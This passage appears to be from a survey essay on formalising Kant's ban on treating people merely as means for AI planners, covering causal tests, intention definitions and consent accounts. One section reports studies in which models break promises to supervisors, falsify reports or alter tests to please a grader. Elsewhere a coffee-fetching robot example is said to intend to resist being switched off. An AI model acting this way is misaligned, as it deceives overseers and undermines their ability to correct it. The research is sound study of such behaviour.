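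Each moral theory can have its own objections, for instance that another option would have saved more lives or would not have broken a rule. The program can therefore compare theories without first converting broken rules into an equivalent number of lives. Researchers have since extended the procedure to plans in which chance can affect any step.

A ban on using people could be one of these theories. After locking up the caretaker, the robot would face the objection that it could have waited and used nobody. Had it waited and the patient died, the objection would be that it should have acted. If the program settles such conflicts by comparing how likely the objections are, the ban becomes one consideration among several. For the ban to be as absolute as Kant's, it would have to take priority over the other theories. The program would also need the result of a causal test for each outcome,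 because the final state is the same whether or not trapping the caretaker helped.

David Abel and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2016, which assumes a single "true" ethical utility function that the agent has to discover by observation. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) objects that this function is what makes it meaningful to call the agent's behaviour moral. Abel's examples therefore do not show that reinforcement learning can reliably find moral policies. For a ban on using people as means, the difficult part would be writing a function that distinguishes such use from harming people as a side effect.

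### Ethical planners in 2026

Recent planners mostly deal with other moral questions. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) study when a machine should depart from its orders. In their example, a user sends a rescue vehicle to fetch a victim, John, but on the way it could save Sheila instead. An agent that combines utility with a rule against entering hazardous areas goes to Sheila by a safe route, and John's deadline expires. Their "dutiful" agent also protects its commitment to John, so it rescues him first and then looks for others it can help.

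Leaving John behind may break a commitment, but it does not use him as a means, since his death does not help Sheila. The agent's rule about hazards could not detect such use anyway, because it compares the state after the next action with the states other actions would produce and does not check whether a harm now makes a later step possible.

*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model to draft ethical rules from general principles such as privacy. A user edits the rules and ranks their importance, and the system turns them into penalties that an ordinary planner tries to keep low. In an earlier evaluation of the method, the language model produced working code 82.2% of the time. A rule could penalise locking someone in a room, but the planner would still do it if every other plan had a higher total penalty. The penalty would also be the same whether or not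 locking the person in helped to achieve the goal, unless the user had written a separate rule for that difference.

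## Whose goals count, and how a machine's goals can be identified

People usually specify an ethical planner's goal, and the causal test for treating someone merely as a means also relies on goals the modeller specifies. Lindner and Bentzen require little more than that these goals come from the model's own variables, so a modeller can often get a desired verdict by changing the goals without changing the facts.

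### Two loopholes in the goal set

In the version of the footbridge model that forbids the push, landing on the track is bad for the man and stops the trolley. If the bystander also slips a sweet into the man's pocket while pushing him, the model gains the equation *hasSweet* := *push* and the entry (*hasSweet*, man, +). The rows of this table differ only in the goals.

| Goals of *push* | Man a means, Reading 1 | Man a means, Reading 2 | Man an end | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
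|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *saved* | yes | yes | no | forbids | forbids |
| none | no | yes | no | permits | forbids |
| *saved*, *hasSweet* | yes | yes | yes | permits | permits |

If the goal set is empty, the push passes Reading 1, because there is no goal that the man's landing on the track could help cause. Reading 1 would then permit any action, including firing into a crowd for no reason, however many people died.

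Requiring every action to have a goal would not stop Reading 1 from permitting the push. The modeller could write that the bystander pushes in order to stretch their arms, and the man's landing on the track contributes nothing to that goal. The requirement would also conflict with Lindner and Bentzen's model of the drowning case, which leaves the goal set empty for refraining.

If the sweet is added to the goals, the push passes the test under both readings. The man is still a means, but he is now an end too, because one goal is good for him and none is bad for him, since his death isn't a goal. Dennis and colleagues count something as a goal only if the action causes it, but this doesn't exclude the sweet, because the man does get it. The meritorious principle then requires the bystander to push, because the push's goals benefit two patients (counting the five as one) and refraining benefits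 nobody.

One repair is to say that an action fails to treat a person as an end if anything it causes is bad for them. That would forbid the sweet, but also the amputation that saves Bob's life.

The problem with the sweet is that it has nothing to do with why the bystander pushes the man off the bridge. The bystander would push him without giving him a sweet, and almost certainly would not push him just to give him one. Using this as a test requires knowing the agent's actual goals, and it is not obvious that a machine has any.

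### Whether a machine has goals of its own

In the example of the home computer that turns on a video game to keep a child quiet, the parent wants to wrap the child's presents, which is good for the child. Suppose the computer's maker wants children to play longer so that it can sell more advertising. The child is an end if the file contains the parent's goal but not if it contains the company's goal instead, although the computer does the same thing in both cases. Lindner and Bentzen write of the agent's goals and expect robots to be agents, so the goals might also be the computer's own.

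On a Kantian view, that last option looks like a mistake. The AI section of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kant's moral philosophy argues that moral concepts apply only to competent moral agents, because they concern the quality of a will that freely sets its own ends. To be such an agent, an AI system would have to see itself as able to go beyond its instructions and as bound by rational standards that it imposes on itself. According to the entry, we are nowhere near building such a system. On this view, AI systems are therefore like infants, pets, hurricanes and calculators, which can cause harm but cannot act wrongly and have no duties.

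Such a system would also be hard to recognise. Kant's arguments that we are free are mostly about how each of us has to regard ourselves, and we extend the conclusion to other people by analogy with ourselves. A machine might merely imitate the behaviour that the analogy relies on.

If machines have no will, responsibility stays with people. The entry lists designers, testers, users, funders and regulators among those responsible. It warns that attempts to make AI itself "ethical" may tempt these people to think they have handed their duties over to it. They would violate the humanity formula if they built or used a system to exploit someone. The entry still mentions programming Kantian principles into machines as one possible approach.

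The goals in the file would then have to be those of whoever builds or uses the machine. This works for the home computer if the parent chose to turn on the game. It is less convincing for a rescue robot that pushes a stranger off a bridge, because its designers had no goal for that particular push. They released the robot, presumably to save lives and make money, so the release is the action to assess. The model then includes the stranger as someone the release has a tiny chance of affecting, and the test has no rule for how large that chance must be to count.

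In *Kantian Deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) replies to the objection about agency by agreeing that AI systems lack free will and cannot be moral agents in Kant's sense, but denying that this prevents anyone from aligning them with Kant's principles. A child who is not yet a full moral agent can still do the right thing, for example by telling the truth out of obedience to their parents without understanding why lying is wrong. We also judge how well a sniffer dog or banking software does its job without praising or blaming it morally.

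Sanwoolu uses the philosopher James Moor's classification, in which an explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to guide its actions, while a full ethical agent can also justify its judgements. Only full ethical agents fit Kant's theory, and HERA is at most a tool for building explicit ones. Sanwoolu thinks that is enough, since the aim is to constrain machines morally, not to hold them accountable. Others have argued that duty-based standards cannot apply to AI because it lacks moral agency. Sanwoolu agrees that AI lacks moral agency but thinks the standards can still apply.

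This seems right, since a speed limiter can keep a lorry within the law even though the lorry cannot understand the law. But Sanwoolu makes the case mainly for the universal-law formula, partly because the other formulas make demands on rationality and the will that machines cannot meet. The restriction seems unnecessary for the humanity formula, which protects the humanity of the person affected by an action. A programmer can try to stop a machine from using people whether or not the machine has humanity of its own.

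The reply still leaves the causal test without a source of goals. A constraint can apply without an accountable agent, but this one still needs a purpose, because whether someone is a means or an end depends on what the action is for. Maxims need a purpose too. Sanwoolu asked Gemini, Google's language model, for the maxim of Harry, who has baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's first answer was that Harry is willing to waste energy. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, the answers included that he cannot afford a better oven. Both fit the story, but Gemini's answers condemned the second less readily. A machine that judged its own actions this way would need a better record of its purposes than a plausible description produced afterwards.

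### Deriving intentions from choices

Some researchers have tried to derive intentions from a causal model so that nobody has to write them in. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) add to the model a probability for each way the agent thinks the world might be, and a utility function, which gives every complete outcome a number for how much the agent values it. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of an action if it would not have taken that action had the action made no difference to the outcome.

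This rough version fails when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be enough. In one of their examples, Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, so he plants a bomb at the table where they are going to have lunch. He would still plant it to kill Sibella if Rufus were about to die of a heart attack anyway, and to kill Rufus if Sibella were. The rough version therefore implies that he intends neither death.

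Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by looking at sets of outcomes. An agent who does *a* intends to affect the outcomes in a set O if O is all or part of a set O′ for which:

```
(a)  EU(a)  ≤  EU(a′, with O′ held as a would leave it)
     for the best alternative a′ in REF(a)
(b)  no smaller part of O′ satisfies (a)
```

EU is expected utility, and REF(*a*), the reference set, contains the alternatives the modeller compares with *a*. Condition (a) holds when the agent would have no reason left to prefer *a* if the outcomes in O′ were certain anyway. Condition (b) excludes outcomes that merely accompany the others. A further definition identifies which value of a variable the agent intends. It is needed when, for example, a patient dies in a risky operation. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

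In the footbridge case, suppose the bystander values the rescue at 5, the man's death at −1, the effort of pushing at −0.5 and the sweet at 0.1. Pushing is worth 5 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.6, and refraining is worth 0. The table shows what refraining would be worth if each outcome were certain to happen anyway.

| Outcome held fixed | Value of refraining | At least 3.6? |
|---|---|---|
| *onTrack* | 5 − 1 = 4 | yes |
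| *stopped* | 5 | yes |
| *saved* | 5 | yes |
| *dead* | −1 | no |
| *hasSweet* | 0.1 | no |

The bystander therefore intends the man to land on the track, the trolley to stop and the five to live, but does not intend the death or the sweet. They also cannot qualify as parts of a larger set, because every set that satisfies (a) includes *onTrack*, *stopped* or *saved*, and each of those satisfies (a) on its own.

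Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same result for a version of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back to the main one and a man's body stops the trolley. The agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If the model uses a single variable for his being hit and his dying, however, the agent does intend his death. They say that this simpler model suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. The problem of closeness then becomes partly a question of what the agent can conceive of separately. This test gives the modeller a reason to choose one set of variables over another, though it would be hard to apply to a robot.

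This definition mostly rules out an empty goal set. If an agent strictly prefers pushing to refraining, there must be some set of outcomes that would remove the preference if they were guaranteed whether or not it pushed. The exception is an agent who values the action for its own sake, such as a gunman who enjoys shooting itself.

The example of the sweet is harder to handle. A modeller can't copy every intended outcome into the goal set, because the definition counts means as intended too. Suppose the amputation model has a separate variable for the loss of Bob's leg. Bob intends to lose the leg because that is how he survives. If that loss were added to his goals, one of his goals would be bad for him, and the Kantian test would forbid the operation. It would be better to copy only the intended outcomes that the agent values for their own sake. Bob's goal is then survival, so the test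 permits the amputation. On the footbridge, the goal is the rescue, so both readings forbid the push.

The verdict still depends on the numbers. If the sweet is worth 0.6 to the bystander, which outweighs the effort of pushing, then pushing is worth 4.1. Refraining is worth only 4 when the man is certain to land on the track, so condition (a) is now met only if the sweet is included too. The sweet is then part of a minimal set, so the man counts as an end and the push passes the test. The verdict changes back if the reference set also includes giving the man the sweet without pushing him. That option is worth 4.6 when his landing is certain, so the landing again meets condition (a) without the sweet.

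Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of reference set to the modeller. In their example, a philanthropist named Daniel values each school and each clinic at 1, and running any programme costs him 1. He picks a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics over one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. If the reference set contains both the other programme and doing nothing, Daniel intends to support only the schools, because he would switch programmes if support for 5 schools were guaranteed. If it contains only doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics, which seems right. Daniel's case therefore needs a smaller reference set than the example of the sweet.

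### Intentions and instrumental goals

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, find a different fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account. Suppose an app recommends videos to maximise viewing time. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, and the app gets its best possible score although its recommendations made no difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition selects the best outcome the agent thinks possible, whether or not the agent can influence it, so it implies that the app intends the user to "watch" only in the cases where the user is asleep.

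Ward and colleagues similarly say that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. They keep the minimal sets, but hold an outcome fixed only in the circumstances in which the agent intends to cause it. The app then intends the user to watch when its recommendation determines whether they do, but not when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. The footbridge model has no uncertainty, so their definition gives the same results there as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

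Their definition also covers the steps towards a goal. In one of their examples, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it would skip any of these steps if the result were certain anyway. These intermediate aims are called instrumental goals. Reading 1 relies on much the same notion, since its test is whether what happens to a person helps to bring about a goal.

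Tom Everitt and colleagues had already defined instrumental goals in causal models in 2021, calling them "instrumental control incentives". Ward and colleagues explain the idea by imagining that the agent could choose how its decision affects one variable independently of the decision's other effects. If that choice would matter to the agent, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the variable. The incentive is possible only if the causal graph has a path from the decision, through the variable, to something the agent values. Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same kind of path, and that any graph with such a path is compatible with some model in which the agent intends the outcome.

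Checking for a path is an easy first test for a modeller. If no path runs from an action through an event that affects a person to anything the agent values, the agent does not intend that event. But an incentive does not reliably identify a means, as the trolley switch shows. Suppose the bystander values the rescue of the five at 5 and the death of a sixth person, on the side track, at −1. Pulling the lever is worth 4, but it would be worth 5 if the pull did not change the sixth person's fate. The bystander therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the sixth person's survival, although that person's death is only a side effect. A callous bystander who doesn't care about the death has no such incentive, because no path leads from the sixth person to anything they value. A ban based on these incentives would therefore stop the bystander who cares about the sixth person but not the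 callous one.

Judging by intention gives the better answer here, because neither bystander pulls the lever in order to kill anyone. Ward and colleagues similarly say that intention concerns why an agent chose what it did, while an incentive concerns whether the agent would gain or lose from having control over a variable.

Halpern and Friedenberg (2025) presented *Intents in Actions* at a conference on AI and law, a field in which intent can decide whether an act is a crime. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) extends causal models to questions about an agent's purposes. It treats the observed values of variables as the results of deliberate interventions and relates them to the counterfactual conditions of those interventions.

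### Reading intentions from behaviour

All this assumes that the modeller knows what the agent values, but people usually don't know this about a trained system. Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that needs no utility function. An observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the system then acts differently. If it does, that is evidence that the system was acting to bring the outcome about.

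In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the far right of each level. Researchers trained an agent on this version and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent still ran to the end of the level, so on this definition it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route, which suggests it had intended to get them.

Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 first intended to get the user to seek help.

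Another of their tests shows that the method can mislead when an intervention does more than fix an outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make C-4, since it stopped once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the prompt named the explosive, or the name may have changed how it balanced helpfulness against harmlessness.

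The method could in principle be used on a rescue robot in a simulator. If the robot no longer pushes the man when a brake will stop the trolley anyway, then stopping the trolley was probably one of its reasons for pushing him. To test whether the robot aimed to kill him, the experimenter could make his death certain whatever the robot does and leave the five in danger. If the robot still pushed him, killing him would not have been its only reason.

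Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the utility-based one if the agent always responds optimally to interventions and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately. The definition is also broad enough to count a thermostat as intending to warm a room if it leaves the heating off when the room is already warm. Kantians would not say that a thermostat sets itself ends, but the causal test requires only a list of the action's purposes. A behavioural experiment can provide evidence of those purposes without settling whether the machine has a will.

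### What a model does when it believes its grader wants something else

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second tendency reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they tested for it by changing what models believe about the grader.

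Behaviour on ordinary tests is weak evidence of a model's goals, because both kinds of model act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Stated reasons are also weak evidence, because a model can act on a belief it never mentions, and its written reasoning often doesn't match its actions. In tests on two versions of OpenAI's o3, the models wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

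Højmark and colleagues trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what different parties prefer. Telling a model directly what the grader wants doesn't work well, since the model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents did not show any AI system acting on those preferences, so a model could not just copy behaviour it had read about.

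They made two copies of each model. One copy learned, for instance, that the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python and that users prefer explicit loops. The other learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

```
rate of compact lists when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops
− rate of compact lists when the grader prefers loops and users prefer them
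```

A positive result means that the model favours the grader over the user. The test sets their preferences against each other because a model that learns only what the grader likes may conclude that users like it too. In early experiments without this contrast, the team could not tell which of the two a model was trying to please. For the main results, they converted the rates to log-odds so that they could still detect differences in behaviour that was already very common or very rare.

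To check the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each model. The model trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On the three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to that model's training than to the method, because the original model already favoured the grader.

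They then tested o3 at four stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clearest on short Python tasks and in a test about a broken promise, and weaker or mixed on some other tasks.

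The promise test resembles Kant's example of the false promise. A model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, but it can complete its coding task only by using that tool. This time the documents describe a conflict between completing the task and being honest, in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership favour opposite sides.

| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader rewards task completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
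|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version made a promise in both conditions, and whether it kept the promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The team found the same pattern in a second test, in which a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report.

Two further models came from the nonprofit Redwood Research, whose training had taught them to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. This kind of training strengthened the tendency to side with the grader. When the models chose between compact lists and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

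These results are good evidence that beliefs about the grader influenced the models' behaviour, because the two copies differed in little else. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training might have changed the models in other ways, and that the trend during training comes from a single run of one model family. The tasks were mostly short programming exercises, and more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs. The method also compares only the parties named in the documents, so it could miss a more important influence.

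A modeller writing a goal set for the late version's promise would now have some reason to include the grader's approval. The supervisor gains nothing from that approval, so if the broken promise is bad for the supervisor and helps to win the approval, the model uses the supervisor merely as a means. But Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues approval for its own sake or to get something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. The causal test depends on which of these is true, because only final goals can make someone an end.

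The same kind of experiment could help show whether a machine treats a person as an end. Suppose a care robot chats to lonely patients. One copy of its model could learn that patients enjoy the chats but the robot's rating system penalises chatting, and another copy could learn that patients dislike the chats but the rating system rewards chatting. If only the second copy chats, the robot probably doesn't chat for the patients' enjoyment. The result would apply only to situations like the ones tested, since a model may seek reward in one kind of task and not in another, and the robot might need a different goal set when it hands out medicine.

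## Consent, which the causal test leaves out

Even when the model contains the right goals, the causal test leaves out whether the person being used agreed, which many philosophers consider decisive. None of Lindner and Bentzen's models has a variable for consent. The test therefore gives the same verdict whether a surgeon takes a kidney from a willing donor or from one tied to the table, unless the modeller changes the list of what is good or bad for the donor.

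Philosophers usually ask first when someone uses a person at all, and then when they use that person merely as a means. The causal test has the same two parts, so one can compare it with the philosophical accounts part by part.

### What counts as using someone

On the simplest view, an agent uses a person by doing something to that person in pursuit of a goal. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a falling child would then be using the spectator. The philosopher Samuel Kerstein's stricter definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also requires the agent to intend the other person's presence or participation to contribute to the goal. The usher does not intend this, because the spectator is only in the way.

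Under Reading 1, whether a person is used depends on whether something that happens to them helps bring about the goal, not on whether they help bring it about. So it sometimes counts a person as used when Kerstein's definition does not, and sometimes does the opposite.

| Case | Used, on Kerstein's definition | A means, on Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An usher pushes a spectator aside to reach a child | no | yes, if the shove affects the spectator |
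| A bystander pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley | yes | yes, if landing on the track affects him |
| Lost hikers secretly follow a man who knows the way down | yes | no |
| A woman moves so that someone else blocks the light from her eyes | yes | no |
| A runner on her usual route enjoys a stranger's singing | no | no |

The hikers are young men stuck on a mountain in the Rockies, late in the day and without water. They recognise a man who parked near them and follow him down, staying out of sight because they are embarrassed to need him. They depend on his knowledge of the mountain, but he never notices them, and nothing that happens is good or bad for him. The affect relation therefore doesn't include him, so he isn't a means on either reading.

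The home computer that turns on a video game to keep a child quiet looks more like the usher. The parent could still wrap the presents if the child were at a friend's house, so on Kerstein's definition the computer arguably doesn't use the child. Under Reading 1, however, the child is a means.

A modeller could bring Reading 1 closer to Kerstein's definition by using the *present* variable from the usher's case, which also gives the right answer for the hikers and the footbridge. This partly answers Olson's complaint that the causal test rests on a subjective notion of affect, because whether a plan would work without someone is a causal question. The test would still miss the two men pushed off the footbridge together, since the rescue would succeed if either one were absent.

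Whether an agent is using someone depends on the situation as the agent sees it. Kleingeld imagines a woman at a music festival who sits down in the dark on what she takes to be a large bag. It is actually a man who has drunk himself unconscious. On Kleingeld's account she is not using him, because he plays no part in her reasoning, though an onlooker might say that she is using him as a seat. Lindner and Bentzen's models give the same result because they contain only what the agent believes, which here is that she is sitting on a bag.

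Kleingeld says an agent uses a person when that person serves the agent's ends in the agent's own practical reasoning. She thinks someone who resuscitates an unconscious jogger out of kindness does not use the jogger, because the resuscitation is the means and the jogger's life is the end. Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, replies that Kleingeld asserts this without deriving it from her definition. The rescuer works on the jogger's body and could not succeed without it.

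Fahmy also describes a thief who takes a shopping bag from an unlocked car. The thief need not think about the owner at all, yet Kant counts attacks on property as clear cases of using people merely as means. A later example from Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, suggests how the theft could count as using the owner. A mine owner who deliberately dumps chemicals on a neighbour's land without asking uses the neighbour merely as a means, apparently because using someone's property is a way of using them. The causal test easily counts the bag's owner as a means, because losing the bag is bad for the owner and gives the thief what the thief wants.

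### Whether the other person could agree

Most accounts of what it means to treat someone "merely" as a means start from Kant's explanation of the false promise. He says that the lender "cannot possibly agree" to the borrower's conduct and so cannot share its end, but he does not say what kind of impossibility he means.

The impossibility of sharing another person's end could be logical. Nobody can make a loan while aiming never to get the money back, because that would be a gift. But a mugger's victim could logically share the mugger's end. She might have been planning to give this man $100 and fail to recognise him in the dark. An account that requires logical impossibility would then imply that he doesn't use her merely as a means.

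The philosopher Christine Korsgaard suggests instead that the lender cannot share the end because the lie prevents him from choosing whether to contribute to it. This applies to the mugger, but it also seems to apply to the hikers, who hide from the man they follow and so give him no choice about guiding them. Many people would not call the hikers' behaviour wrong. Lina Papadaki replies that preventing a choice matters only if the other person has a right to make it, and the man may have no right to decide who walks behind him on a public mountain. That is plausible, but a program would then need a list of rights as well as a causal model.

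A third possibility is that sharing the end would be irrational because it would defeat some end the other person has and would not give up. In *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009), Kerstein objects that this condemns ordinary sport. Tennis players who want to win a tournament cannot rationally share their opponents' end of winning it, but they do nothing wrong by playing to win. The causal test condemns the chess player for a similar reason, though in that case the problem is the entry that marks the win as bad for the opponent.

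Other accounts concentrate on consent. The philosopher Onora O'Neill holds that people can consent to something only if they could stop or change it by refusing. Deceived people cannot consent because they don't know what there is to refuse, and coerced people cannot because their refusal makes no difference. But the unconscious jogger cannot refuse either, so O'Neill's condition seems to forbid the rescue. It also seems to forbid arresting a suspect, who cannot stop the arrest by objecting. Fahmy points out that forbidding arrests conflicts with Kant's political philosophy, which allows officers of the state to use force.

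One could say instead that an agent uses someone merely as a means only if the agent made consent impossible. This permits the rescue of the jogger, but it excuses a man who rapes someone a stranger has drugged. It also condemns a husband who lies to his sister-in-law about his plans because she would give away his wife's surprise party.

In Korsgaard's version of possible consent, an action fails the test only if its nature makes consent impossible. A false promise fails because nobody can accept it as a promise while knowing that it is false. Kleingeld objects that this test does not rule out a surgeon killing a healthy person for their organs without their consent, since an extreme altruist could agree to that.

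In another of Kerstein's counterexamples, a passenger takes a taxi without knowing that someone has hypnotised the driver into accepting every request. The driver cannot refuse, yet the passenger seems innocent. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* replies that the example confuses whether the driver is able to refuse with whether the passenger's maxim leaves room for a refusal. Korsgaard and O'Neill ask only about the maxim, and this passenger would have looked for another taxi if the driver had said no. The distinction is useful for programming because a designer can inspect a machine's policy much more easily than a stranger's state of mind.

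### Whether the other person would have reason to agree

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed asking instead whether the other person could rationally consent, meaning whether they would have sufficient reason to consent. He thought that people have reasons to protect themselves and impartial reasons to do what is best for everyone, and that either kind is often sufficient to act on.

In Parfit's own variation on the footbridge case, a bystander can save five people by opening a trapdoor under a man, whose body will set off the train's automatic brake. The man has good reason to refuse, but since five people would live, he may also have sufficient reason to agree. If so, this view has the surprising result that a bystander who is careful to use people only in ways they could rationally accept does not use him merely as a means. By the same argument, a surgeon could kill a patient who is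 begging not to die without using the patient merely as a means. In *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, Kerstein (2023) sees the same risk in Ronald Green's proposal that we use people merely as means only when we use them in ways they "could not also impartially accept".

Parfit takes the footbridge result as a reason to reject Kant's principle, but Kleingeld takes it as a reason to doubt Parfit's reading of that principle, since Kant never says that one may steal or make false promises whenever the victim could rationally consent. Her argument seems stronger. If the ban rested on rational consent, it would depend largely on harms and benefits, although it was supposed to limit what one may do for the sake of good results. Rational consent would still be tempting to program, because a computer could estimate it from those harms and benefits without asking anyone.

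### Making the use conditional on consent

A person's actual consent does not seem to be enough to keep an agent from using him merely as a means. Kleingeld gives the example of a genocidal dictator who subjects members of an ethnic group to dangerous medical experiments. One of them, a committed utilitarian, agrees because he believes the results will help humanity. The dictator laughs at this and would have used him anyway, so it would be odd to say that she uses all her victims merely as means except him.

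Kleingeld therefore places the requirement on the agent. On her definition, an agent's conduct counts as mere use exactly when:

1. Another person serves as a means to the agent's ends.
2. The agent does not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use conditional on the person's consent.
3. The consent in question is genuine, actual consent to being a means to that end in that particular way.

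She finds support in Kant's lectures on natural law, where he says that a servant must be an end as well as a means and "must also will it". An employer who offers fair terms to everyone has a good maxim, but still cannot use people who prefer to work elsewhere. Consent is genuine only if the person is competent, understands what the use involves and its purpose, and was not deceived or manipulated into agreeing.

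The dictator uses her victims merely as means because their consent makes no difference to her. Claudia Blöser, one of Kleingeld's critics, imagines a dictator who takes only willing subjects, apparently because she is confident of finding enough of them. Kleingeld replies that this dictator also uses her subjects merely as means, since she limits herself to willing subjects for convenience and not on principle.

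The consent account also has difficult cases. The encyclopedia describes a patient who arrives at an emergency room unconscious and whom only an experimental treatment could save. The doctor gives the treatment as part of a study, so she seems to use the patient, and she cannot ask for consent first. The woman who lets someone else block the light has not asked for consent either, yet it seems absurd to accuse her of using him merely as a means. The philosopher Paul Formosa makes exceptions for people who are unable to consent, but these cover only the doctor's case.

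Fahmy thinks these accounts go wrong by generalising from the false promise. A borrower's duty to repay is consent-sensitive, meaning that the lender can waive it. Other duties are consent-insensitive, and nobody can waive them. Fahmy proposes instead that an agent uses someone merely as a means when that use violates a duty of either kind owed to them. The arresting officer has no duty to ask the suspect's permission, so the arrest passes this test. The drawback is that anyone applying the test must first know what people owe each other. Fahmy accepts this and derives the duties from the other half of Kant's formula, which requires us to treat humanity as an end. A programmer would therefore have to write a list of duties before implementing the test, and writing that list would take most of the effort.

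*Consent and the Mere Means Principle* rejects consent accounts altogether. It argues that Kant's word *einstimmen*, which translators render as "agree", is closer to "align", and lists twenty passages to show that "consent" would often make no sense. It also points out that servile people may consent to others using them merely as means, and that Kant thinks people can use even themselves this way. It concludes that no set of conditions defines mere use, and that we have to judge each action by the agent's intentions, circumstances and culture, which no algorithm can do for us.

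The argument about translation is weaker against Kleingeld than against accounts that depend on that one sentence, because she also relies on what Kant says about servants and contracts. The argument about duties to oneself identifies a real gap in her account. Kleingeld deliberately leaves out cases of using oneself, so her definition can't be used to judge suicide or amputation, both of which the causal test covers.

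### Three cases compared

The table shows whether each account finds that the agent uses someone merely as a means. The rational consent verdicts come from applying the encyclopedia's version of Parfit's standard. In the false promise, Bob borrows $100 that he intends to keep. In the flowers case, he gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia.

| Account | False promise (Alice) | Flowers (Alice) | Footbridge (the man) |
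|---|---|---|---|
| Causal test, Reading 1 | yes | yes | yes if landing on the track affects him, no if only his death does |
| Causal test, Reading 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rational consent | yes, unless the money does enough good elsewhere | no | possibly not |
| Kleingeld | yes | yes, unless Bob asks her and would accept a refusal | yes |

All the accounts condemn the ordinary false promise, so that case does little to help choose between them. The flowers example helps more, because the causal test and Kleingeld's account condemn Bob for different reasons. If he also aims at Alice's happiness, he passes the causal test but fails Kleingeld's account, because he still uses her without asking. If he instead tells her about Celia and she cheerfully agrees, he satisfies Kleingeld's account, provided he would have respected a refusal. He still fails the causal test, because Alice's happiness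 is not among his goals.

Kleingeld's account is more lenient than Lindner and Bentzen's test in most everyday cases, though asking permission to give someone flowers may seem excessive. Under her account, a passenger need not care whether the taxi driver earns a living, as long as the passenger would not ride without the driver's agreement. Alice may give Bob $100 knowing that he can never repay it. Lindner and Bentzen's test forbids both transactions if the entries and goals stay the same.

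### The autonomy principle

Kim and colleagues give consent a place in a formal test by comparing people's plans. Each plan consists of an action and the reasons the agent takes to justify it. In their notation, C(*a*) ⇒ A(*a*) means that agent *a* regards the conditions C as justifying the action A. The autonomy principle requires *a*'s plan to be consistent with the ethical plans of others. For another agent *b*, whose plan is C′(*b*) ⇒ A′(*b*), the two plans are consistent when:

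```
◇ₐ P( A(a) ∧ A′(b) )   ∨   ◇ₐ ¬P( C(a) ∧ C′(b) )
```

Here P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". The plans are consistent if *a* can rationally believe either that both people could carry out their actions or that their reasons for acting could never hold at the same time.

In one of their examples, *b* wants to catch a bus from a stop across the street. *b*'s plan is to cross if *b* wants the bus, the stop is on the other side and no cars are coming. *b* starts to cross without noticing an oncoming car, and *a* pulls *b* back. *a*'s plan is to stop *b* from crossing if a car is coming and *b* is about to step out.

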